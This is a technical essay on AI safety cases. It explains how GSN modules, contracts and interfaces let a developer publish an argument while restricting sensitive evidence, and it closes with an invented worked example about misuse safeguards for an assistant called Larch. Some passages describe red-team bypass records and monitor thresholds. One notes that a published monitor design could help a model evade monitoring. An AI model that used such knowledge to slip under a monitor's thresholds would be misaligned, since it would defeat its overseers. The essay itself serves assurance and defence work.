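# Safety arguments with restricted evidence: keeping a public case checkable when some modules are withheld

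## Assurance cases and the evidence they cannot publish

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has some stated property. When that property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The practice has since spread to cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings and, since 2024, to developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Anthropic and Google DeepMind both write about safety cases in their safety policies.

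Some of the evidence for an AI safety case would do harm if it were public. For example, a company that claims its model's safeguards withstand attack has a record of the attacks, and publishing it would help future attackers. But without the record, outsiders are missing part of the evidence for the company's claim. One remedy is to divide the case so that the sensitive material sits in restricted parts and the rest still makes sense to outsiders. It is harder to say whether outsiders would then have any reason to believe the conclusion.

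### What a case contains and who reads it

In industries such as energy and transport, assurance once meant following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this, since a firm could follow every rule without ever thinking through how its own plant might fail. Safety cases put the burden on the developer to make that argument. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, start from the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, and they give a case four components:

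- The objective, or top claim. In their sketch of a case for an AI model, the claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, and "unacceptable" means a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people.
- The argument, a hierarchy of smaller claims that together imply the top one.
- The evidence, such as test results, expert consultations and the reports of outside testers.
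- The scope, or context, in which the claim holds. The model in the sketch is open to anyone with a free online account, and the case lapses once the model's abilities have grown past a stated margin.

The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Feakins and colleagues add that work on the case should begin with the design and continue until the system goes out of service.

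Safety arguments depend on readers who challenge them. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), is the manual for one common way of drawing these arguments. Under the standard, the author lays out the basis for a claim and the reader's role is to "comprehend and challenge" it. The standard states plainly that a tidy diagram does not make an argument true. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who held that a society can place trust sensibly only if people can "actively check one another's claims".

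Burr and Leslie also give an example of an unchecked safety case, that of a Nimrod aircraft the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The review blamed complacency and box-ticking rather than secrecy, but people find errors like these only by reading the argument closely, and every restriction on who may read it excludes some who might find them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers call external scrutiny essential to accountability, though they had to work without any hazard and risk documents behind the case. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases in general work, although most practitioners think they do.

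### A fragment in goal-structuring notation

Goal-structuring notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, shows an argument as boxes and arrows. Here is an invented fragment about a model M, written as a list.

- Goal G1: Offering M to the public adds no unacceptable risk of a biological attack.
- Context C1: M runs on the developer's own servers with its filters on, and "unacceptable" has the meaning that the developer's safety policy gives it.
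- Assumption A1: Nobody outside the company has a copy of M.
- Strategy: Argue over the ways a malicious user might get help, which are asking outright, tricking the safeguards, and persisting until something works.
- Goal G2: M refuses outright requests for help with such an attack. Solution Sn1: results of the refusal tests.
- Goal G3: Known tricks for getting round the safeguards do not yield usable help. Solution Sn2: report of the red team, the people whom the developer hired to attack the model.
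- Goal G4: Staff close the accounts of persistent attackers before they succeed. Undeveloped.

In GSN, a goal is a claim, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the lower goals bear on the higher one. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to a piece of evidence and makes no claim of its own. Context sets the terms and conditions under which a claim holds. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Both context and assumptions apply to everything below the point where they attach. A justification, the remaining core element, gives the author's reason for a choice. A hollow diamond marks a goal as undeveloped, which means the author has not yet argued for it, as is the case with G4 in the fragment.

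In the diagram the arrows run from G1 to the strategy and from the strategy to G2, G3 and G4, and each one means "is supported by". SCSC reads them together as a single assertion: if all the lower claims are true, that is enough to establish the upper one. In logical symbols, where the arrow means "implies", and granting C1 and A1,

(G2 ∧ G3 ∧ G4) → G1.

A critic can challenge this argument in two ways. She can doubt one of the lower claims, in which case she will want to see the evidence for it. She can also doubt that the lower claims imply G1. For example, an attacker might be able to split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions and spread them over twenty accounts. The strategy would then have missed a route, and G1 would not follow however good the red team's report was. To make this second objection, the critic needs the exact wording of every claim, along with its context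 and assumptions, but no secret documents.

### Why publication can do harm

Most older safety cases concern accidents, and publishing them rarely makes an accident more likely. Releasing a wing's fatigue analysis, for example, does not make the wing crack sooner. A detailed account of how a reactor's protection system fails is one exception, since it would interest a saboteur, but engineers have tended to leave that problem to others. As Feakins and colleagues point out, safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields despite efforts to join them, and the idea of a "national security safety case" would surprise many safety engineers.

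The fragment above crosses that boundary. It is called a safety case, but it has to hold against someone who is trying to defeat the safeguards and can read whatever is published. Suppose the red team tried 400 tricks and three of them sometimes worked, but too rarely and too partially to undermine G3. Before publication, an attacker has to find those three among the 400. Afterwards, he can look them up, refine them and share the results. The report was accurate when the red team wrote it, but publishing it could make G3 false, a risk that does not arise with evidence about the wing.

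Attack methods are therefore the clearest thing to withhold, at least until the developer fixes the weakness, and perhaps longer if the same attack works on other companies' models.

Results of tests for dangerous capabilities are a more mixed case. A bare score reveals little, but a breakdown by task could show a malicious user which steps of a project the model does well and which still need a human expert. The model's graded answers may themselves be hazardous. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, and the test then measures memory as well as ability. The same can happen with a published evaluation script, which Buhl and colleagues list among the evidence that a case would normally contain.

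The design of a monitor, the system that watches for misuse, is sensitive because someone who knows what it flags, and how many flags trigger human review, can stay just below the threshold. If the monitor is meant to catch misbehaviour by the model itself, publishing the design could also help the model evade it, since the design might appear in the model's training data.

Unlike other withheld evidence, trade secrets mostly protect the developer. A full description of the system would include its architecture, training compute and fine-tuning details, which competitors would like to have. Some of this information could also help a reckless newcomer build a dangerous model, so the commercial and safety reasons for withholding it overlap. But a company also has ordinary reasons to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't tell whether it is withholding evidence for safety or to avoid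 embarrassment.

The commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit combine risk and commercial sensitivity in a single exception to transparency. The signatories, including Google, promised to be transparent with the public except where this "would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" out of proportion to the benefit to society (Fortune, 2025). They also promised to share more detail with their home governments. The commitments are voluntary, so each company judges for itself whether the exception applies.

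### Three ways to withhold

The crudest method is to write the full case and black out the dangerous lines. If the developer blacks out G3 and the red team's report in the fragment, the reader sees that G1 is meant to follow from G2, G4 and a claim they cannot read.

The two premises she can read establish nothing about G1 by themselves, because GSN treats the support as an "indivisible combination". She also cannot test the step from premises to conclusion, because the bar could cover anything. A suitable hidden premise could complete the argument for any conclusion, and "if G2 and G4 are true, then so is G1" would always work. The hidden line might even restate G1 in different words, making the argument circular. GSN forbids this, but she has no way to detect it.

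Redacting A1 would do damage that is harder to notice. The reader would see a complete set of goals and take G1 as a claim about the model in general, when the developer had claimed it only for as long as nobody steals a copy. Redacting the contents of the red team's report, but leaving the wording of G3 in place, keeps the argument intact. The reader can still check that G1 follows from the three goals, and she knows which of them she is taking on trust. But an editor who is looking for dangerous sentences has no particular reason to treat a claim differently from its evidence.

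A summary reads more smoothly than a redacted case, but it hides what has been left out. "Extensive red-teaming found the safeguards to be robust" might stand for G3, or for G3 and G4 together, and it omits A1 without any sign of the omission. A blacked-out passage would at least show that something is missing. The developer also has to keep the summary consistent with the full case every time the case changes. Summaries are useful for readers without the training to follow the full argument, but they are a poor substitute for it.

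The developer splits the case into modules where the argument already divides. All four goals stay public word for word, along with C1 and A1. Everything beneath G3 moves into a restricted module, a self-contained part of the case with its own claims, argument, evidence and context, which only named readers may open. In its place the developer leaves a public entry stating that a red-team report exists and supports G3, and explaining why outsiders may not see it. The undeveloped diamond would be wrong here because it would mean that nobody had made the argument. Core GSN has no symbol for an argument that exists but is closed to the reader, though its modular extension has "away goals", which cite a claim argued in another module, and contracts, which record how modules fit together.

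This is the best of the three methods for a critic because it fully preserves her second line of attack. However, the developer must plan the division early, and there may be no clean way to divide the case if sensitive details run through every branch. G3 is also hard to word, because it must be specific enough to dispute without revealing the tricks. Calling the safeguards "robust", for example, is too vague. Even if G3 is well worded, the reader still has not seen why it is true.

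### What the outside reader may conclude

Burr and Leslie, who work at the Alan Turing Institute in London, want to extend assurance cases from safety to goals such as fairness. They listed as an open question how a case should include sensitive evidence that its authors cannot make public. They suggested building up the capacity of independent auditors and presenting cases in layers, so that different parties see different amounts and non-specialists get a layer in plain language. Separately, they proposed modular cases as a way to divide the work when several organisations build one system, and noted that modular cases were still an unsettled topic even in the established safety literature. Combining layers with modules gives a case with a public layer over restricted modules.

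They did not say how a reader of the outer layer should judge a claim whose support lies in an inner one. This is a problem under their own account of evidence. They argue that whether something counts as evidence depends on whether its recipient judges that it supports a reasonable inference, and someone who has never seen the red team's report cannot judge that. The central question is what such a reader may conclude about G3, and hence about G1, and there are four main answers.

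- A well-specified interface is enough: if the module's public face states exactly what it claims, relies on and assumes, outsiders may build on the claim much as an engineer builds on a component's data sheet.
- An unseen module leaves its claim unsupported, so the outside reader should treat G3 as a bare assumption and ask what the case is worth without it.
- An independent reader must open the module, and the public may rely on G3 only as far as it can rely on that person's competence, access and freedom to report.
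- Evidence can be verified without being shown, because cryptography and related techniques can let an outsider confirm particular facts about a hidden document or test without reading it.

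## How goal-structuring notation divides an argument into modules

GSN gained modules to make aircraft electronics cheaper to modify, not to keep evidence secret. In integrated modular avionics, many functions share a set of computers, and engineers can move functions between them during the aircraft's life. A traditional safety case describes one fixed arrangement. In *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, Tim Kelly (2001) rejected two ways of adapting it. Developers could argue for every possible arrangement in advance, which is far too expensive beyond a small number of processors and functions. Or they could argue for one arrangement and write a new case after each change, which loses the flexibility that made the design attractive. Bate and Kelly made the same criticism of "monolithic" safety cases in *Architectural considerations in the certification of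 modular systems*.

Kelly proposed dividing the safety case into modules that roughly match the parts of the system. Engineers who replace one computer would then rework only the module about that computer, as long as the claims that other modules depend on still hold. Without such boundaries, people often have to recheck the whole case after a small change, because nobody can show which parts they can safely skip.

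A module boundary that contains the effects of a change can, with some adjustment, also hide the module's contents from a reader. But Kelly designed his boundaries for engineers who had to fit their arguments together, and he wanted more of each module to be visible than a developer with secrets might like.

### Kelly's module interface

Each module covers one aspect of the system, and an author can divide a case into modules in two directions. A vertical cut separates a claim from the argument beneath it, so that a claim about software in the system's case becomes the top claim of the software's own case. A horizontal cut separates an argument from one of its assumptions. For example, one module might contain the argument that engineers have dealt with every identified hazard, while a neighbouring module contains the argument that they identified all the hazards.

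Other modules deal with a module through its interface, for which Kelly lists seven items:

1. the goals that the module addresses and offers to others
2. the evidence it presents
3. the context it defines, including assumptions and justifications
4. the goals it leaves for other modules, as yet unnamed, to support
5. the goals it borrows from named modules
6. the evidence it borrows from named modules
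7. the context it borrows from named modules

He compares this to the "rely-guarantee" method of specifying software, in which a programmer states what a piece of code may assume about its surroundings and what it will deliver if the assumptions hold. Item 1 is the guarantee and items 4 to 7 are the conditions it relies on. Items 2 and 3 must survive when someone joins the module to others, meaning that no other module may contradict them. Put loosely, a module offers a conditional. If R stands for everything it relies on, K for its context and G for the goals it offers, the module argues that

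(R ∧ K) → G.

In Kelly's interface, which he calls a "grey box", the author may keep intermediate goals private but has to list every piece of evidence and every statement of context, however deep in the argument it sits. He rejected a simpler interface that would hide all the internal detail, because undeclared assumptions are dangerous when someone reuses a component in a new setting, and he gives the Ariane 5 rocket as an example. A GSN solution only refers to evidence, so the list would contain the title of a test report but not its contents. An outsider with this interface would therefore see the list of evidence and the conditions on the claim, but not the reasoning that connects them.

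### Joining two modules

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a consortium of aerospace companies, tried out Kelly's method on an aircraft system in a project that the UK Ministry of Defence funded in 2006. In *Safety Case Composition Using Contracts*, Fenn, Hawkins and colleagues describe the results and give an example of two modules, small enough to follow in full. One module covers the applications that run on an aircraft's computers, and the other covers the architecture, the shared platform underneath. The applications team needs to know that one application cannot interfere with another by sending it stray data, and the architecture keeps applications apart by giving each its own partition. Here are the two interfaces, with some invented detail to fill every row.

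| Interface item | Applications module | Architecture module |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals addressed | AppsSafe: the applications are acceptably safe | Partitioning: applications in different partitions can exchange data only through approved channels |
| 2. Evidence presented | Sn1: application test report | Sn2: partition analysis |
| 3. Context defined | C1: three applications run, in partitions p, q and r | C2: the analysis covers partitions p and q; C3: description of the processor |
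| 4. Goals requiring support | NoComms: the architecture prevents undesired communication between applications | None |
| 5. Borrowed goals | None | None |
| 6. Borrowed evidence | None | None |
| 7. Borrowed context | C3, from the Architecture module | None |

Kelly's procedure for joining them has three steps.

To match the goals, the engineers compare item 4 of each module with item 1 of the other. NoComms needs support, and Partitioning looks like a candidate, although the two claims are worded differently. The Architecture module leaves no goal open, so there is nothing to match in the other direction. A partial match is acceptable because a third module may supply the rest.

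The engineers now check that the contexts and the evidence are consistent. C1 puts the third application in partition r, but C2 limits the architecture team's analysis to p and q, so the Partitioning goal gives no assurance about that application. The architecture team could fix this by extending the analysis to r, updating Sn2 and rewriting C2 to cover all three partitions. The engineers would also compare Sn1 with C3, in case the application tests ran on a different processor.

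*Resolve the cross-references.* The Applications module borrows C3, so someone confirms that the Architecture module does contain a C3.

Once the modules fit, the engineers record the agreement in a contract. Kelly's format has four parts.

| Part of the contract | Entry |
|---|---|
| Participating modules | Applications, Architecture |
| Goals matched | NoComms, which Applications requires; Partitioning, with which Architecture addresses it |
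| Context and evidence held to be consistent | C1, C2 (revised), C3; Sn1, Sn2 (revised) |
| Cross-references resolved | C3, which Applications borrows from Architecture |

The contract is most useful when a module changes. If the architecture team replaces its partitioning software, the team checks whether it can still support Partitioning in the agreed context. If it can, the Applications module needs no rework.

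Kelly also advises that a claim that crosses a module boundary should name the property achieved and leave out how the engineers achieved it. NoComms, for example, doesn't mention memory protection or any other mechanism. Kelly wanted suppliers to be able to swap one mechanism for another, but this wording also suits a developer who wants to state a claim without revealing the mechanism behind it.

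He also warns that a system made of safe parts may still be unsafe. Components can interact in ways that no single module covers, so the case needs further modules about combinations of components and their interactions. A case could miss a hazard from such an interaction even if every pair of modules had a perfect contract.

### Why a table was not enough

Fenn and colleagues found the contract tables hard to use. A table records that Partitioning supports NoComms, but has no place to explain why. In the example, Partitioning allows data through approved channels and NoComms rules out undesired communication, so someone has to argue that nothing undesired can travel through an approved channel. The tables were also separate from the diagrams, so a reader of the argument could not see that a contract existed. The group proposed writing each contract as a small GSN argument, with room for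 a strategy and a justification between the matched goals.

Consistency of context gave them more trouble. Kelly asks whether the contexts of the two modules agree, and the simplest proof would be that they match. Fenn and colleagues expect this almost never to happen when different specialists write the modules. The architecture team may define its context in terms of operating-system modes that the applications team has never heard of. Their alternative has two parts: the supporting goal must satisfy the supported goal within the supported goal's own context, and it must be possible for both contexts to be true at once. For the example, the contract has to establish

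(Partitioning ∧ C1 ∧ C2) → NoComms.

The original C2 shows why both parts matter. "Three applications run in p, q and r" and "the analysis covers p and q" do not contradict each other, but the implication fails because the analysis does not cover r.

In their version of the example, the limit to p and q is stated below the Partitioning goal, inside the Architecture module. A reader who looked only at Partitioning and its directly attached context would think the claim covered every partition. They therefore require the contract to include any lower-level context that narrows the goal, and any context the goal inherits from above. They still describe compatibility of context as a known problem that needs more work. The problem is even harder when the person checking is allowed to read only one of the two modules.

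### The modular rules in the 2021 standard

Version 3 of SCSC's standard keeps Kelly's scheme and absorbs the working group's contract modules. Its main elements are these:

- An away goal is a copy of a claim whose original is in another module. The author draws it as a goal with a strip across the lower part that names the other module.
- An away solution and an away context do the same for a reference to evidence and for a statement of context. There are also away assumptions and away justifications, mostly for use in contracts.
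- A module reference points to another module as a whole. Placed under a goal, it means that the module's entire argument supports the goal.
- A contract reference points to a contract module, which shows how goals in one module support a goal in another.
- The public decorator is a miniature module symbol in the corner of an element. It means that other modules may cite the element.

For a public reader, an away goal is much better than a module reference because it includes the claim that the other module supports. From a reference such as "See the red-team module", a reader can learn only that an argument exists somewhere, which is little better than a blacked-out goal.

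The standard has two kinds of diagram. An argument view shows the goals, strategies and solutions inside one module. An architecture view shows only the modules and the links between them, and one arrow may represent many links. An arrow from module 1 to module 2 means that at least one goal or strategy in module 1 depends on something in module 2. Two modules may support each other, as long as the combined argument isn't circular. An architecture view reveals little, but it lets an outsider see how many public modules depend on a restricted one.

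Kelly wanted a module's interface to list all its evidence. Under SCSC's 2021 standard, the default interface includes every public goal, every goal that needs support and the context relevant to them, but it includes a solution only if the author has made that solution public. The consistency check now covers only context, although the example contract table still has a column for evidence. A module can therefore comply with the 2021 standard without revealing what evidence it contains, or how much. Kelly's older interface is better for an outsider who wants at least a list of the withheld documents.

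A module may also have several interfaces, some more restrictive than the default. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021), a set of slides, gives one purpose as protecting intellectual property when a company builds a third party's product into its own system. The company can publish interfaces of different scope to different partners. This resembles the layered cases that Burr and Leslie wanted, except that the interfaces are for business partners rather than the public.

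A restrictive interface may hide goals, but any goal it shows should come with all the context, assumptions and justifications that bear on it. This rule prevents the kind of damage that redacting A1 would do to the fragment about model M. It makes no exception for sensitive assumptions, so a developer who has one would have to reword it, withhold the goal as well, or break the rule.

After Kelly's three steps of matching goals, checking context and resolving references, the guidance adds a fourth, in which the engineers check whether the supporting goals are relevant and sufficient. If the match is inexact, they look for further goals to cover the shortfall, or confirm that the supporting goal is at least as strong as the one it supports. An outsider with only the wording and context of the goals could attempt much of this step.

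### What a citation commits its author to

An away goal repeats the cited claim word for word, so the public sees the same claim as readers with access to the restricted module. A developer cannot tell the public that its safeguards "withstand attack" while the restricted module argues only that they withstand most attacks in a certain list. The developer also cannot soften a sensitive phrase in the public copy alone. If the original claim names a secret technique, the developer has to rewrite the original, so whoever writes the top claims of a restricted module should write them for publication from the start.

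The rule applies only to a claim's text, so an author can still disguise its label and location. The guidance lets an author give an element a different identifier in an outer module's interface, partly to avoid exposing how the inner argument is organised. For example, if a module named Software contains another named Applications, a citation from outside can name Software as the source without revealing that Applications exists.

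Nobody can confirm that two texts match without seeing both, or at least a reliable copy of the hidden one. SCSC expects people to check cross-references against a module's published interface, and makes the module's author responsible for keeping that interface accurate. This division of labour is reasonable between companies that can hold each other to a contract, but a member of the public has no contract to enforce against the author.

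An author also cannot develop an away goal in the module that cites it; any argument for the claim must go in the claim's home module. Suppose a developer has a restricted red-team report and public test results that bear on the same claim. It cannot attach the public results beneath the away goal, but it can give them their own goal beside it, so that the two goals together support the claim above them. Readers can then see which part of the support they can inspect.

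Fenn and colleagues explain the prohibition by saying that an away goal is only a reference to a goal elsewhere, which "may or may not be supported". Supporting the reference would not support the goal itself. Outside readers cannot tell from the symbol whether the goal is supported, because it looks the same whether the goal's home module contains a finished argument or none. SCSC requires a public goal cited in a contract to have adequate support in its own module, but only people who can open the module can check this.

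An author may place support beneath an away goal only in a contract module, and only if the original goal is to be supported by contract. In the avionics example, the contract module would show a copy of NoComms at the top and a copy of Partitioning below it. NoComms must then remain undeveloped in the Applications module, and the contract module may not contain anything beneath Partitioning.

The third commitment is easy to overlook. An author who links a goal to an away goal asserts both that the cited claim supports the goal and that the claim's context is consistent with the context and assumptions in force where it is cited. In the guidance's example, one module needs a property to hold seven days a week, but the other argues for it only from Monday to Friday. The contract between them is invalid, however good the evidence for the weekdays.

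The same thing could happen in the fragment about model M, where G1 concerns M running with its filters on. If the red team had tested an earlier set of filters, the wording of G3 might be the same and the red team's report might be accurate, but the citation would be false because the two contexts differ. To make the citation honestly, somebody has to know both contexts. If the developer splits its staff as strictly as its documents, with one team on the public layer and another on the restricted modules, it may have nobody who knows both contexts.

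### "Public" in GSN

In GSN, "public" means that other modules may cite an element. It does not give permission to publish the element. A defence contractor's safety case might contain dozens of public goals that nobody outside the project ever reads. If a company posted an entire diagram on its website, any goal without the decorator would still not be "public" in the standard's sense.

Engineers decide which goals to make public for practical reasons. Fenn and colleagues prefer to have as few public goals as possible, because each one is a promise that later changes may break, but they note that a module with more of them is easier to reuse. They also assume that the person assembling the whole case may need to look at a module's private goals and ask the owner to make some of them public. A private goal is therefore one that colleagues should not build on without asking. It may be harmless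 to publish, while a public goal may be worded in a way that the developer could never publish.

The modular rules and their guidance include no symbol to show that a module is confidential, who may read it, or why the author has withheld it. The guidance does allow an author to hide part of an argument for privacy by using a restrictive interface. But the interface lists only what the author has chosen to show, so a reader can't tell whether something was left out because it is secret or because it is unnecessary detail.

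Some existing symbols come close to marking a module as restricted. The "to be supported by contract" decorator marks a goal whose support should come from another module through a contract that the author has not yet disclosed. It indicates intended support, so it cannot represent an argument that already exists. The standard also lists an older "constraint" symbol, which it now discourages, and gives the example of a component whose source code is "not available for inspection". SCSC recommends an ordinary context statement instead. A developer could also use a context statement to say that a module is restricted, but each developer would choose its own wording, and a reader comparing two cases would have to work out whether the statements mean the same thing.

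### SACM and the formal account

GSN is one notation among several. The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), from the standards body Object Management Group, is a common data format that lets software exchange assurance cases written in different notations. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* gives the translation:

| GSN | SACM |
|---|---|
| Goal | Claim |
| Away goal | Claim marked as a citation, with a link to the claim it cites |
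| Solution | ArtifactReference, which points to an item of evidence stored in a separate package |
| Module | ArgumentPackage |
| Contract module | ArgumentPackageBinding |

The main difference is that GSN connects modules through away elements, while SACM connects packages through elements that their interfaces provide. SCSC nevertheless treats contracts in the two systems as equivalent in meaning. The translation also defines "public" as available for citation by away goals in other modules, and it converts a goal's public status to a simple text tag in SACM. A developer could add a "restricted" tag in the same way, and software could carry it along with the claim, but other people's tools could not interpret it.

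SACM separates evidence from argument, which is convenient for a divided case. The argument file contains only a pointer to the red team's report, and the report can be stored in another package with its own access controls. The pointer's name and description may still reveal something about the report.

A data format specifies how to store the links but not which links make sense. Denney and Pai (2015) addressed that question in *Towards a Formal Basis for Modular Safety Cases*, after finding that the standard of the time was ambiguous, above all about modules, and that this made it hard to write software to handle modular arguments. They defined modules and contracts mathematically and gave conditions for a module to be well formed and well scoped, where scope concerns which modules may cite which. Modules can contain other modules, and this hierarchy limits how far a citation can reach.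 Denney and Pai considered letting a module cite the contents of a neighbour's inner modules, or reach two levels down into its own, but observed that this would weaken the benefit of enclosing an argument in a module.

The guidance in Version 3, published six years later, similarly restricts an away goal to citing a goal in an interface directly visible to the citing module. Scope in this sense governs only citation between modules, so the developer has to use other means to manage who has the right to read a module.

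Denney and Pai also built a preliminary version of their theory into AdvoCATE, their software for writing safety cases. Precise rules like these let software detect a citation that points to a missing goal or reaches into a module it should not. It could confirm, for example, that the contract between the two avionics modules refers to goals that exist and that nobody has placed an argument beneath the copy of Partitioning. An engineer still has to judge whether an approved channel on the aircraft could carry undesired data.

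## Building a public layer over restricted modules: a worked example

Larch is an invented AI assistant that anyone can use through a website. Tests without safeguards showed that the model could give a beginner enough hacking help to shut down a water or power supply. The developer has added safeguards and wants to publish a case that Larch now gives attackers no serious help. Much of the best evidence records how testers got past the safeguards, so the developer divides the case into a public layer and two restricted modules. It marks how sensitive each item is, chooses where to draw the boundary, words the claims that cross it, bridges any gap between internal and public wording, writes an entry for each piece of withheld evidence, and tests the result for leaks.

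### The undivided case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a full case for an assistant much like Larch. The attackers are novices, people with little experience of the field and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts draw up a set of harmful requests that a novice would want answered, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. The developer records how much time each tester spends getting past the safeguards. When the system would have banned a tester, the developer tells him and adds time to his score instead of closing his account. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account.

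An "uplift model" turns these times into an estimate of risk. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift is R with the assistant on offer minus R without it.

In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by using up the attacker's time. If he makes Q requests a day, then r requests take r/Q days. Evading the safeguards adds E(r) days, so

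p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unsafeguarded(r/Q).

Suppose an attacker needs 90 answers and can use three a day. Without safeguards, he would finish in 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days, his chance of having succeeded by day 90 is the same as it would have been by day 30 without them, and many attackers will have given up by day 90.

Clymer and colleagues use three main claims to argue that the added risk stays below a threshold. First, the assistant can push the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one route. Second, the risk along that route stays below the threshold as long as the safeguards are in place and the developer follows its procedures. Third, the safeguards will stay in place and keep working. Clymer and colleagues warn that the numbers in the uplift model are highly uncertain, and that the argument is hard to make for attacks that need only a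 few requests.

They could publish the whole example because its developer is hypothetical. It contains no working attack, no list of harmful requests and no real monitor. Larch's developer has all of these. It arranges the argument under four claims, which start out as rough notes:

- Coverage: the developer has considered every way in which Larch could give attackers serious help.
- Safeguards: the safeguards resist attempts to get past them.
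- Monitoring: the developer catches people who misuse Larch.
- Response: if something fails, the developer fixes it in time.

The developer can argue for Coverage and Response in public. Most of the evidence for Safeguards and Monitoring would help attackers.

### Marking each item

Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Managing security evidence in safety-critical organizations*, interviewed twelve practitioners at six companies in the automotive and medical industries. Interviewees at two of the companies wanted each piece of evidence to have a sensitivity level that determines how people handle it. Larch's developer applies the same idea to smaller units, marking each claim, figure and assumption separately, because a red team's report usually mixes material that would help an attacker with a good deal that would not.

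| Item | Use to an attacker | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of "serious help" | None | Publish |
| Results of hacking tests on the model | Shows which stages of an attack it does well | Publish by broad stage only |
| The red team's skills, pay and independence | None | Publish |
| The set of harmful requests | A list of useful questions | Restrict |
| Bypass methods that worked | Saves him the search | Restrict |
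| Time that each method took | Ranks the methods | Restrict |
| What the monitor flags, and how many flags prompt a review | Lets him stay just below the limit | Restrict |
| How often the developer retrains its filters | Shows how long a new method will last | Publish in coarser form |
| The most the developer will pay for a bypass on the black market | Tells sellers what to ask | Restrict |
| Time limit for fixing a failure | Little | Publish |

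The retraining and black-market purchases come from Clymer and colleagues, whose hypothetical developer updates its filters every 24 hours and buys up bypasses that a novice could afford.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives four examples of details a developer may have good reason to restrict: the layout of internal infrastructure, sensitive details of monitors, security settings for a particular deployment, and proprietary test materials. It calls for the structure of the argument, its assumptions, limitations and thresholds, and at least part of the evidence to be public. This makes publication the default, and whoever marks an item "restrict" should have to write down what somebody could do with it. If the only reason for restricting an item is that it makes the company look bad, the developer should publish it.

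Restricting evidence also creates practical problems. An interviewee at one of the six companies told Mohamad and colleagues that sharing sensitive evidence with suppliers, customers and auditors was a significant challenge, and could add bureaucracy and delay. Another, at a truck manufacturer, objected to storing all the evidence in one place, because proof that a product is secure is also "attractive material for attackers". Interviewees at three companies suggested a tool that holds links to the evidence instead of the evidence. Larch's developer stores each restricted module separately and keeps the index of links out of the public layer.

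### Choosing where to cut

Kelly advises giving each module closely related objectives and keeping its dependence on other modules low. He also suggests putting arguments that will change often in separate modules from those that will not. He gave this advice to make cases easier to maintain, but it also suits a secret module, since the developer has to make every claim that crosses the module's boundary safe to publish.

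There are eight claims beneath Safeguards and Monitoring. Five concern the red team's test:

- The requests in the test are typical of what attackers would ask.
- The safeguards in the test were no stronger than those in service.
- The testers were at least as capable as novices.
- The model behaves in tests as it does in service.
- Getting past the safeguards took longer than the answers were worth.

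The other three are about the monitor:

- It flags people who are preparing an attack.
- Staff act on the flags in time.
- A banned user cannot easily come back.

The developer could place the boundary just above the documents, keeping all eight claims public and restricting only the evidence. Readers would see much of the argument, but the developer would have to find safe wording for all eight claims, and the full set would show an attacker how the defences fit together. The developer could instead place the boundary just below the top claim and restrict everything else. One claim would cross it, but readers would learn only that the developer thinks Larch is safe. Having fewer claims cross the boundary is therefore better only if enough of the argument stays public for readers to test the step to the top claim. Larch's developer places the boundary directly below Safeguards and Monitoring,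 so two claims cross into the public layer.

The Safeguards module also relies on a figure from the Monitoring module, because the red team's scores include time for replacing banned accounts. Merging these two restricted modules would remove the dependency, but the developer keeps them separate because the monitor changes every week and the red team reports every quarter. A merger would also give everyone who may read about the attacks access to the monitor's settings.

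This cut hides some harmless material. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer hires testers for their skill at getting past safeguards, pays them large sums for succeeding, and makes sure they own no shares in the company. None of these details helps an attacker, and they are the part of the evidence that an ordinary reader can judge best. Larch's developer will put them in the public entry about the red team's report.

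### Wording the claims that cross

The developer checks that a publishable claim could still turn out to be false by writing, next to each draft, an observation that would refute it. Here are three drafts of the Safeguards claim.

*Larch's safeguards are robust.* This is safe to publish, but nothing that an outsider managed to do would clearly refute it.

*No method in families 1 to 12 gets usable answers to the test requests in less than 41 hours.* One such method succeeding faster would refute this. But attackers could learn from the claim how well the safeguards hold, and its meaning is unclear to readers who don't know what the twelve families contain.

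*A novice who wants Larch's help with an attack will, on average, spend more time getting past its safeguards than the help saves him.* This claim would be false if an outsider with no special skill could repeatedly get past the safeguards in an afternoon and the answers saved weeks of work. Publishing the claim reveals no method or figure.

The developer chooses the third draft. It adapts a remark by Clymer and colleagues that experts may not need an uplift model at all if evasion clearly takes longer than the answers save. In the notation above, let s(r) be the time that r answers save. With an unguarded Larch, an attacker gets as far in r/Q days as he would get alone in r/Q + s(r). With the safeguards he needs r/Q + E(r). If

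E(r) > s(r) for every r,

he would have got there sooner without Larch, and the uplift is zero or less. This holds for the average novice. A lucky one may find a way through on the first day, so the top claim needs Monitoring as well.

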